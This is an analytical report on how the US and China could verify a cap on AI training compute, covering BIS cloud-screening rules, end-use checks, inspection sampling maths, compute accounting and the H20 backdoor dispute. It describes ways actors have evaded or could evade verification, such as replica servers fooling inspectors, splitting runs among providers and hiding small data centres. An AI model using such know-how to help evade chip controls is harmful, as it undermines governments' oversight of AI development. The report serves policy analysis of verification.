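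BIS then acted without the bill, announcing its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication four days later. The threshold for companies based in China and the other listed countries is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure for rating chips), equal to about 750 H100s. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, so a court challenge could undo part of it.

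The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for customer screening by the data centres they supply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the duties:

- A supplier has to obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control any customer directly or indirectly.
- If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping. BIS will otherwise presume that it knew of a violation.
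- Suppliers must warn the data centre that it will need permission if it later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold.
- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Another law firm's note, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), says the rule also covers a customer outside China that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. To comply, a data centre operator may have to find out who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give the operator the right to ask.

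These duties are mainly about who the customer is. The main exception in which BIS considers use is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. A company such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could presumably rent chips for that purpose without a licence, so long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The data centre would have to be confident that the chips did nothing else, but it can't read the customer's code. Tang and colleagues' data contained no recommender systems, so their results don't show that a classifier could distinguish them from other uses.

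The threshold is also a poor fit for a cap on training runs, because it limits computing speed rather than total computation. At full speed, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the strictest proposed ban, in about 15 days, so a customer could break such a cap twice a month while staying within the American rule.

### Would it help an agreement?

Of the tools that keep chips from rivals, only customer screening produces a continuous record of how chips are used. A provider's logs cover every hour that a customer rents, while an inspector sees a data centre only on the day of the visit. Inspectors would need that hourly record to add up the computing used in a training run.

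Cloud screening logs cover only rented chips. Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, and governments and armies have their own machines, so these organisations would be screening themselves. Screening therefore often adds least for the largest training runs, which matter most for an agreement. An agreement could require every owner of a large cluster to keep the same logs, but inspectors would then be relying on records written by the organisation they were inspecting.

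Customers can also split their work among providers. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres, giving it 3,500 with no site above the American threshold. If it then used them all for one training run, the sites might count as linked under the rule, but none of the five providers could easily tell. Classifiers also become less accurate when a run is spread among providers, according to Ansari. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers report in a standard form so that a regulator can combine the totals. Within one country that is an administrative problem, but if a customer rented half its chips from Amazon and half from Alibaba, neither the American nor the Chinese government would have the full total unless they pooled their records.

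A foreign government would need answers to several questions, and most of the evidence would expose something about the customer.

| What the other government would ask | What the provider could show | What that would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Who rents large numbers of chips? | Identity and ownership records | The provider's customer list |
| How much computing did each customer use? | Chip-hours and bills | The size and timing of each customer's projects |
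| Was the customer training a model? | Power, memory and network readings | Possibly the type of model |
| Did the run follow the agreed rules? | Nothing reliable without access to code or data | Trade secrets |
| Are any chips or customers missing from the records? | Nothing | Not applicable |

The sensor readings in the third row are more sensitive than providers tend to think. They contain no customer data, but Tang and colleagues could usually work out from one minute of such readings which network was running. A rival's analysts with months of readings from an American lab might learn a good deal about its methods. As classification improves, companies should be less willing to hand over the raw readings.

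Providers could instead hand over only conclusions, such as a customer's total FLOP and whether the work was training. American officials would then have to trust Alibaba's reports about Chinese customers, and Chinese officials would have to trust Amazon's. Domestic screening works because the government can punish a provider that lies, but under an agreement that same government might be telling the provider to lie. Proposals for chips that sign records of their own work are partly meant to avoid relying on providers' reports.

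Spot checks are a possible compromise. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares them to selective tax audits and suggests them for less risky domestic customers. Under an agreement, each side could see the full records of a few of the other's customers, picked at random, so most customers would reveal nothing beyond a total. Even then, a provider couldn't prove how a customer had used its chips without observing the customer's code or data. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it and can certify which program ran, might eventually change that. Companies would also worry about how much they might have to disclose. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that governments could make providers disclose far more than usage figures to find out what customers are doing, despite the providers' promises of confidentiality.

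There is already a small sign that Chinese companies might screen customers on Washington's terms. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires recipients to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. To get H200s, a Chinese buyer would therefore have to screen its own customers under an American rule.

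## How do end-use checks work, and why has China allowed some of them?

An end-use check requires someone to inspect the goods in person, whereas officials can examine a cloud provider's logs or a chip's timed replies remotely. American officers have done these checks in China with the Chinese government's consent, under a 2004 understanding. China has therefore already accepted, on its own territory, one of the tools the United States uses to keep technology from rivals.

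### A check from start to finish

Before it approves an export, BIS may carry out a pre-licence check, sending an officer to find out whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. A post-shipment verification is a visit after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and what the buyer is doing with them. Commerce Department OIG (2026) uses "end-use checks" for both.

In 2008 GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how BIS checked chipmaking equipment sold to China. Together with BIS's later practice, the process runs roughly like this:

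1. BIS approves the sale with conditions. It might allow only civilian use, or forbid the buyer to make circuits with features below a certain size. The American exporter holds the licence and has to tell the buyer about the conditions.
2. BIS decides whether to check the shipment, based on who the exporter and buyer are, how sensitive the goods are and how many there are.
3. An officer visits and inspects the goods, or the records of what happened to them. The officer confirms that they are at the declared site and that the buyer is using them as the licence states, and notes any evasive answers.
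4. If BIS can't establish that the buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, a public warning to exporters.
5. If BIS finds a violation, it can fine those responsible or refer them for prosecution. It can also put a foreign buyer on the Entity List, whose members need a licence that BIS rarely grants. It issued only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

Under these guidelines an officer could pass a buyer by reading its records, without seeing the machine. Officers also used to neglect to check whether buyers met the licence conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found that BIS had made post-shipment checks on few of the 26,340 licences it approved in three years, and that these checks gave only "limited assurance". BIS then changed its procedures to count a visit as successful only if the officer can check the conditions.

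American exporters tend to receive the largest fines. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for sales to a company on the Entity List. BIS can fine foreign buyers too, but IAPS notes that the Justice Department has to seek extradition to try them. For a Chinese company, losing access to American goods is probably the more serious threat.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about three times as many as in 2004. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. Export control officers, BIS staff who work from American embassies and consulates, did about 88% of all the checks. There were only 11 of these officers in 2025, according to the U.S. House text of the Export Controls Enforcement Act, a bill to post more of them. By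 these figures, each officer made nearly 150 checks in the year, or about three a week, often across several countries.

Staff from the International Trade Administration, an agency that mainly promotes American exports, do some of the remaining checks. In a 2025 review of firearms exports, GAO warned that BIS lacked reasonable assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial.

### The 2004 understanding

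For years before 2004, China restricted how many checks American officials could make and what they could look at. According to a later account by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), China's vice minister of commerce and the US under secretary in charge of BIS created the End-Use Visit Understanding by exchanging letters in April 2004. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) describes procedures for visits and a way to consult on any problems.

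The letters are not public, so most of what outsiders know about their terms comes from American officials and politicians. China's commerce ministry must consent to each check, and only one full-time American export control officer may work in the country, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, which summarises a congressional report of December 2023. The same report criticised a rule requiring checks in China to take place within 180 days, compared with up to five years elsewhere, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

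China hoped to get more American technology in return, and the Bush administration offered it fairly openly. Kenneth Juster, the under secretary, said in October 2004 that the United States could license exports more flexibly to countries that gave its officers access. He also reported that visits in China were going ahead without "any resistance" and had found no diversion, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). The lack of findings is weak evidence that no diversion was happening, because the ministry had agreed to every visit in advance.

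The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to build on the understanding with *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). The rule required exporters to obtain a statement about the buyer from the Chinese ministry for most licensed sales above $50,000. BIS expected this to make visits easier. The rule also created a "validated end-user" scheme, which let trusted Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences if they kept records and accepted on-site reviews.

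But BIS had not agreed with the ministry on the terms of those reviews. When it named the first five companies in October 2007, the ministry's spokesman complained that Washington had not consulted China enough and said American officials should not visit any of them without permission, according to a press report quoted by Export Law Blog (2007). The ministry also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two sides had settled the terms. BIS requested a single review under the 2004 understanding as a stopgap, but the two sides postponed it. In March 2008, BIS's officer in Beijing told GAO that she didn't know of any procedures for the reviews.

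GAO recommended suspending the scheme, and by December 2008 BIS had drafted a rule to do so, according to The Washington Times (2008). A month later China agreed to on-site reviews. The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* credits that agreement with reviving the scheme, and BIS approved another Chinese company in April 2009. The timing suggests that the risk of losing easier access to American goods helped change the ministry's mind, though the agreement's text is classified and neither government has explained the decision.

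Ordinary checks were also rarer than might be expected from the licence conditions. Between 2002 and 2007 BIS approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 required a post-shipment check. GAO found that such checks remained limited even after 2004. It had the number of checks but could not publish it, because the Commerce Department argued that disclosure would help violators.

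### Sixty days to answer

A government that has to approve each visit can block one by not replying. In October 2022 BIS started to penalize Chinese companies for such delays. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) describes the policy. If the host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the tougher Entity List. That process could therefore start about four months after the request, even if the company had wanted the visit.

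BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy, including Yangtze Memory, a major chipmaker. It also removed nine that it had verified. For those already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

Visits soon resumed. On 16 December 2022 BIS removed 26 Chinese organisations from its Unverified List after completing checks, and it credited the new policy, according to TMTPost's *US Removes 27 Chinese Parties from Export-Restricted Unverified List*. It removed 27 more in August 2023 and another four that December, including the state-owned China National Erzhong Group, for a total of 57 in a year. BIS said China was cooperating better, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified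 List* (2023). However, four days after the last removals took effect, BIS added 13 Chinese organisations that it had been unable to verify, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023) reports.

The Chinese government did not present this as giving way to pressure. In 2022 the commerce ministry said that additions to the list seriously damaged the international trading order. After the August 2023 removals it credited the "joint efforts" of both countries, and the foreign ministry spoke of "mutual respect", according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Beijing presumably found it easier to accept visits that it could describe as cooperation.

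It is unclear how much checking still happens in China, because the latest annual report gives no breakdown by country. A July 2026 copy of the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still says that BIS officials conduct end-use checks. China now gets less in return for allowing checks, because BIS revoked the validated end-user authorisations there in September 2025. BIS said these had let chipmaking equipment reach Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China without licences.

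### What consent cost

China gave up little by accepting these visits. Officers could look only at American goods that a Chinese company had chosen to buy, and only at the place where the company had said they would be. The ministry could turn down a visit that worried it. If China had refused all visits, Chinese companies would have lost access to American suppliers, particularly after 2022.

Those terms made the checks less reliable. Asking the ministry for permission warns the company that an officer is coming. The company could have a chip in its rack for the visit and move it after the 180 days had run out. One officer can see only a small share of the goods, and half a day is too short to question staff, go through records and inspect a large data centre.

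The checks still had some value for export controls. BIS blacklisted companies it couldn't verify, and added 13 more despite China's cooperation in 2023, which may have made some buyers more careful. An agreement limiting AI computing would need firmer evidence, because the government approving the visits might be the one cheating. The visits also appear to have gone only one way, since no published account mentions Chinese officers inspecting American companies.

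### Methods that could be ready in a year

In a September 2026 IAPS study, Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald looked for ways to improve on this and chose ten verification methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place within about a year.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Traces a sample of chips through sales and shipping papers | Low | Not invasive |
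| On-site inspection | Compares serial numbers in the building with records | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Directed video walkthrough | Tells staff on a live call what to film | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Orders the owner to hand over a particular chip | High | Relatively invasive |
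| Timing check | Measures how fast a chip replies | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter customer checks | Looks into who owns and controls a buyer | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of customer checks | Reviews whether exporters screened buyers properly | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | Compares declared use with the buyer's actual business | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of computing supplied | Adds up what a cloud firm provided to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

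Avellar and Grunewald say they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. A "high" rating means that shell companies, brokers set up to smuggle and well-resourced firms with links to a state would all find evasion hard.

That seems generous for on-site inspection. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. IAPS reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already in China when inspectors came. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. IAPS now advises inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet, test whether machines are running and look for tampered labels. For stronger proof, they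 can use attestation, in which a switched-on chip identifies itself.

In a return request, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that was secretly in another country would be hard to bring back in time. China could use the same method, for example by having its consulate in San Francisco request chips from Californian data centres. BIS would need the central registry that IAPS proposed for timing checks, and staff who could tell a real chip from a copy.

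Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods "rely, to some degree, on trusting the exporter or chip owner", who supplies the documents and could falsify them. They argue that each method still makes cheating more expensive, and that the costs add up when BIS combines several. This is a reasonable defence for export controls, where raising a smuggler's costs is useful in itself, but it is less reassuring for an agreement, since a government could afford those costs.

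### How many chips must an inspector look at?

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose the records list 10,000 chips at a site and 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. Each serial number that the inspector picks at random has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that 60 picks all turn out to be there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

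Smaller gaps are much harder to find.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that 60 random checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 29 |
| 500 | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 45% | About 300 |
| 10 | 6% | About 2,600 |

The size of the site hardly affects the chance of finding a gap of a given percentage. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, 60 checks would still have about a 95% chance of finding a 5% gap. But that gap would be 5,000 chips, enough for a substantial training cluster. If the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues argue, inspectors would have to check more serial numbers at bigger sites.

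The arithmetic also works only if the inspector has an accurate list of what should be there, because chips that were never on the list can't show up as missing. IAPS points out that BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, not what is on site now, and that most buyers do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS. The inspector also has to choose which serial numbers to check. If the owner can steer the visit towards full racks, 60 checks may find nothing however many chips are missing.

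Replicas further reduce the chance of catching a cheat. If a replica replaces each of the 500 missing chips and the inspector recognises replicas only half the time, the chance falls from 95% to 78%. If the inspector recognises one replica in ten, it falls to 26%. Testing each machine properly takes time, and in the half-day the Chinese ministry sometimes allowed, an officer working alone would have about four minutes for each of the 60 chips, including the walk between racks.

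## How much of a compute limit could these tools check?

Sampling serial numbers can show whether listed chips are where they should be, but a compute limit also depends on what those chips do and on unlisted chips. The table compares the three verification tasks with the three denial tools, as Nvidia and the US government were using them at the end of 2026.

| Tool | Do known chips do only permitted work? | Do new chips enter the monitored stock? | Is there a hidden reserve? |
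|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows that a chip is near its declared site. Covers recent Nvidia chips at foreign cloud firms. Misses what the chip is computing. | Shows that a delivered chip has switched on near its destination. Covers the same chips. Misses chips that smugglers take before anyone switches them on. | Shows nothing, because hidden chips don't reply. With a registry, officials would know which chips had gone silent, but not where they were. |
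| Customer screening | Shows how many chip-hours each customer used. Covers chips that cloud firms rent out. Misses what the customer's code did, and chips that owners use themselves. | Shows who expects to use new chips before the supplier ships them. Covers foreign data centres that buy controlled chips. Misses customers who lie about who they are. | Shows nothing about chips outside the provider's records. |
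| End-use check | Shows that a sample of chips was in the racks on one day. Covers exported chips if the host government agrees. Misses everything between visits. | Shows that a sample of chips reached the buyer. Covers the few shipments that BIS checks. Misses replicas that fool the inspector. | Shows when a site holds fewer chips than the records list. Covers declared sites. Misses undeclared buildings. |

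The last column is the weakest, although a count of chips has already exposed one large gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of helping to move processors to China, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Import records showed how many chips to expect, but the count did not show where the other 50,000 had gone. Under an agreement, Chinese inspectors would have no such records for American data centres unless American companies provided them. American inspectors would need the same from Huawei.

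### Testing a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the proposed caps. Assume that each H100 averages 40% of its full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the cap by this figure gives about 290,000 chips. A company would need more H100s than that to break the cap in 100 days, so counting chips looks like a promising way to catch a violation.

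Now suppose that location checks and inspections have confirmed that a company has exactly 100,000 H100s. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the most that these chips could do in a year is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is three times the cap. Even at 40% of full speed, the company could reach the cap in about 290 days. It could also spend the year answering customers' questions or training hundreds of small models with the same chips in the same racks. So a chip count alone isn't enough to distinguish allowed work from forbidden work.

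A chip count alone would be enough to check the limit only for small owners. Fewer than about 32,000 H100s can't reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, even at full speed. Half as many could reach it in two years, so an agreement that exempted small owners would also have to limit how long a run may last.

For everyone else, inspectors need to know what the chips did. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner logs its chips' work, and inspectors verify as much of the log as they can. The owner must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The 100,000 chips have 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least 278 million of them, so inspectors would have to verify more than 68% of the year's work to rule out a violation. With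 a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to verify about 99.7%.

Customer screening could supply some of those logs. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, get almost all their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Those companies already record the chip-hours, though not what the chips were computing.

### Whose chips do the tools reach?

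The 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide are H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit of computing power, rather than physical chips. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents, as China's share of it confirms. They attribute 1.12 million, or 5.5%, to China, and Epoch says that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives Epoch's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as chips traced to their owners are H100-equivalents too.

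The smuggling allegations that Epoch has collected involve about 157,000 physical chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector checking serial numbers would count the chips, but a cap on computing power would have to be measured in H100-equivalents. The distinction also affects Fleet Intelligence's estimated 0.5% share of the world's stock, which would be around 1.2% if all the GPUs it covers were B200s, a newer chip that Epoch counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

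Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, owned over 70% of the stock at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI elsewhere puts their share at about two-thirds. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPU chips, which Nvidia's software does not monitor. Epoch's range for the TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million gap is nearly five times the 290,000 needed for the 100-day run.

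Most of these chips are also in the United States, where the denial tools do not apply. *AI Chip Imports*, a data explorer announced in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in the rest of the world, mostly in countries such as Malaysia. The tools would cover at most that share, even if every chip there came from an American company and replied to every location check. An agreement between the United States and China would depend mainly on chips inside those two countries.

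Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, all from Huawei's own Ascend chips. At 40% of full speed, the site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in just under a year. None of the three tools covers it, because its chips are not US exports.

Chips like these now matter more to China than Nvidia's do. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, which Huawei's chips may not reach in practice. Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia overall, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects that to fall to 11 times in 2028.

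*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's reported shipments of 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, since a hundred times that rate would be more than 100 million chips a year. The Council's more useful estimate here is that if China bought three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. American tools would then cover a large part of China's stock of computing power, but only if Beijing allowed both the purchases and the checks.

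Smuggled chips are a further gap. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Epoch reached it in two ways:

- It added up allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allowed for cases that nobody had detected. It assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the trade, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000.
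- It estimated how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many each sells in a year. This method gave about 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but both rely heavily on press reports, some of which may describe the same chips. If the low estimate is right, there are just enough smuggled chips in China for the 100-day run. Dealers often sell them by the dozen or the hundred, though, so a well-organised buyer, perhaps the state, would have to bring them together.

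Older chips should become a smaller problem. The amount of new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, chips more than two years old provide about a sixth of all the computing power sold, so a rule that applied only to new chips would soon cover most of the world's stock. But a sixth of 20.2 million is more than 3 million H100-equivalents, about eleven times what the forbidden run needs. If that growth continued through 2026, the world now has at least twice as much computing power as Epoch's totals for the end of 2025.

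### Stricter caps and hidden capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten study how verification holds up as a cap gets stricter, and call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones both hold up well, because inspectors could still cut the power to a building and watch the few companies that make chips. Under a strict enough cap, a cheat might be able to build a secret chip factory, but the factory would be easier to find than the small data centre it supplied.

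Hidden chips are harder to find under a lower cap, because fewer chips are enough to exceed it. The table again assumes a 100-day run at 40% of full speed, and about 1 kilowatt per H100.

| Cap on a training run | H100s needed | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Very likely |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless the owner disguises it |
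| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | No, since the chips would fit in three shipping containers |

The last column rests mainly on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Chinese-made chips may be easier to spot than the table suggests, because the computing equipment at Horinger needs about 2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Newer American chips provide more computing power per megawatt, so a data centre below 10 megawatts will be able to hide more of it every year.

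The number of places to search also rises as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would help narrow the search, but inspectors would still have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and hospitals. An owner with its own generator might not appear in the records.

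A cheat could also split the 290,000 chips among many small sites and link them over the internet. This is harder than using a single data centre, and nobody has shown that it works for the largest models. But Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

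If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, they would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, but that first count would have to miss very few. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want checks that would make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. For the 100-day run, this would mean leaving the government with fewer than 2,900 hidden H100s, or about 0.014% of the stock at the end of 2025. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP probably doesn't require checks this strict, because the run would take nearly three years on 29,000 hidden chips, and someone might well reveal it in that time. But the same chips could do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in only ten days, so a cap at that level would need stricter checks.

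Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They treat a chip as under control once it is in a monitored facility, without asking who does the monitoring. When they judge that known and new chips are manageable, they therefore assume that the two governments have already solved much of the trust problem.

### What is ready now

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about it or enforce rules on it, using four grades that range from usable now to speculative.

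| Method | Readiness | Where Ansari thinks it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | A treaty |
| Location tracking by software | Near-term | An agreement between two states |
| Customer screening | Near-term | Rules within one country |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research | A treaty |
| Proof of training, in which a verifier replays parts of a logged run | Needs research | A treaty |
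| Off-switches in the hardware | Needs research | A treaty |
| Chips that start a run only when several governments approve it | Speculative | A treaty |

Apart from inspection, the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. The three denial tools are among the more mature methods, and Nvidia's location requirement and the November rule on customers have since advanced two of them. But counting FLOP and proof of training, the two methods in the table that would directly help inspectors verify compute accounts, still need research. The grades are Ansari's own judgement from published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit.

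Ansari, citing earlier research, expects secure on-chip mechanisms to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari also thinks chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to impose them only until some point between 2032 and 2036. Deployment may take less than four years. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the first year of a new design would provide about 60% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year. The other 40% would still be far more than a cheater would need, so inspectors would have to find and monitor those older chips by other means.

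Scher and Thiergart, whose catalogue for MIRI lists 37 measures for locating AI chips, are more hopeful about simple methods. They think governments could set up a registry of chips and their owners in less than a year, and start inspections sooner. In November 2024 they judged secure on-chip mechanisms to be at least two years away. Those two years have passed, and MIRI was still warning in March 2026 that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key. A secure processor added to existing chips might be quicker, taking one or two years to develop and another year to produce.

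Until then, Scher and Thiergart would make up for weak technology with more access, including visits to count chips, round-the-clock cameras and guards on the doors. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore rely most on end-use checks, the oldest of the three denial tools, but on a much larger scale. BIS has 11 officers abroad, too few to station even one at every data centre above 10 megawatts.

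## Why might China refuse these tools, and would the United States accept them at home?

Visits, cameras and chip records all require the consent of the inspected country. China let American officers visit buyers partly because it wanted American goods, but in 2025 it objected to the prospect of American checks inside the chips themselves. The dispute that followed, over Nvidia's H20 chip, is probably the best guide to how China would respond to such checks in an agreement.

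### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after American export rules stopped it from selling them stronger chips. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20 too. In May, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters about his plans for a bill (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). He wanted the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, but that blocking unlicensed chips would be harder. The Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress later that month with Foster among its sponsors, required only the tracking.

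In mid-July the Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the main Chinese texts. The ministry said manufacturers could use these backdoors to turn on cameras and microphones or send back data. It suggested that people in "key confidential positions" use domestic chips and operating systems. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan told officials to explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

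On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. It ordered the company to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents, citing Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Its statement, which Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) summarises in English, gave two grounds:

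- American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions.
- American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were mature.

Neither point was based on a flaw that Chinese engineers had found in an H20. Independent experts had told Reuters much the same about tracking, so that point was fair. The point about shutdown was weaker, because Foster himself had said that stopping unlicensed chips would be more complex.

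A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimated that Nvidia faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC opened one into Micron, the American memory-chip maker, in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

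Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, still asked for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published an article claiming that the H20 might have backdoors in its hardware and software, according to Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China*. It also called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and reminded readers that they could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

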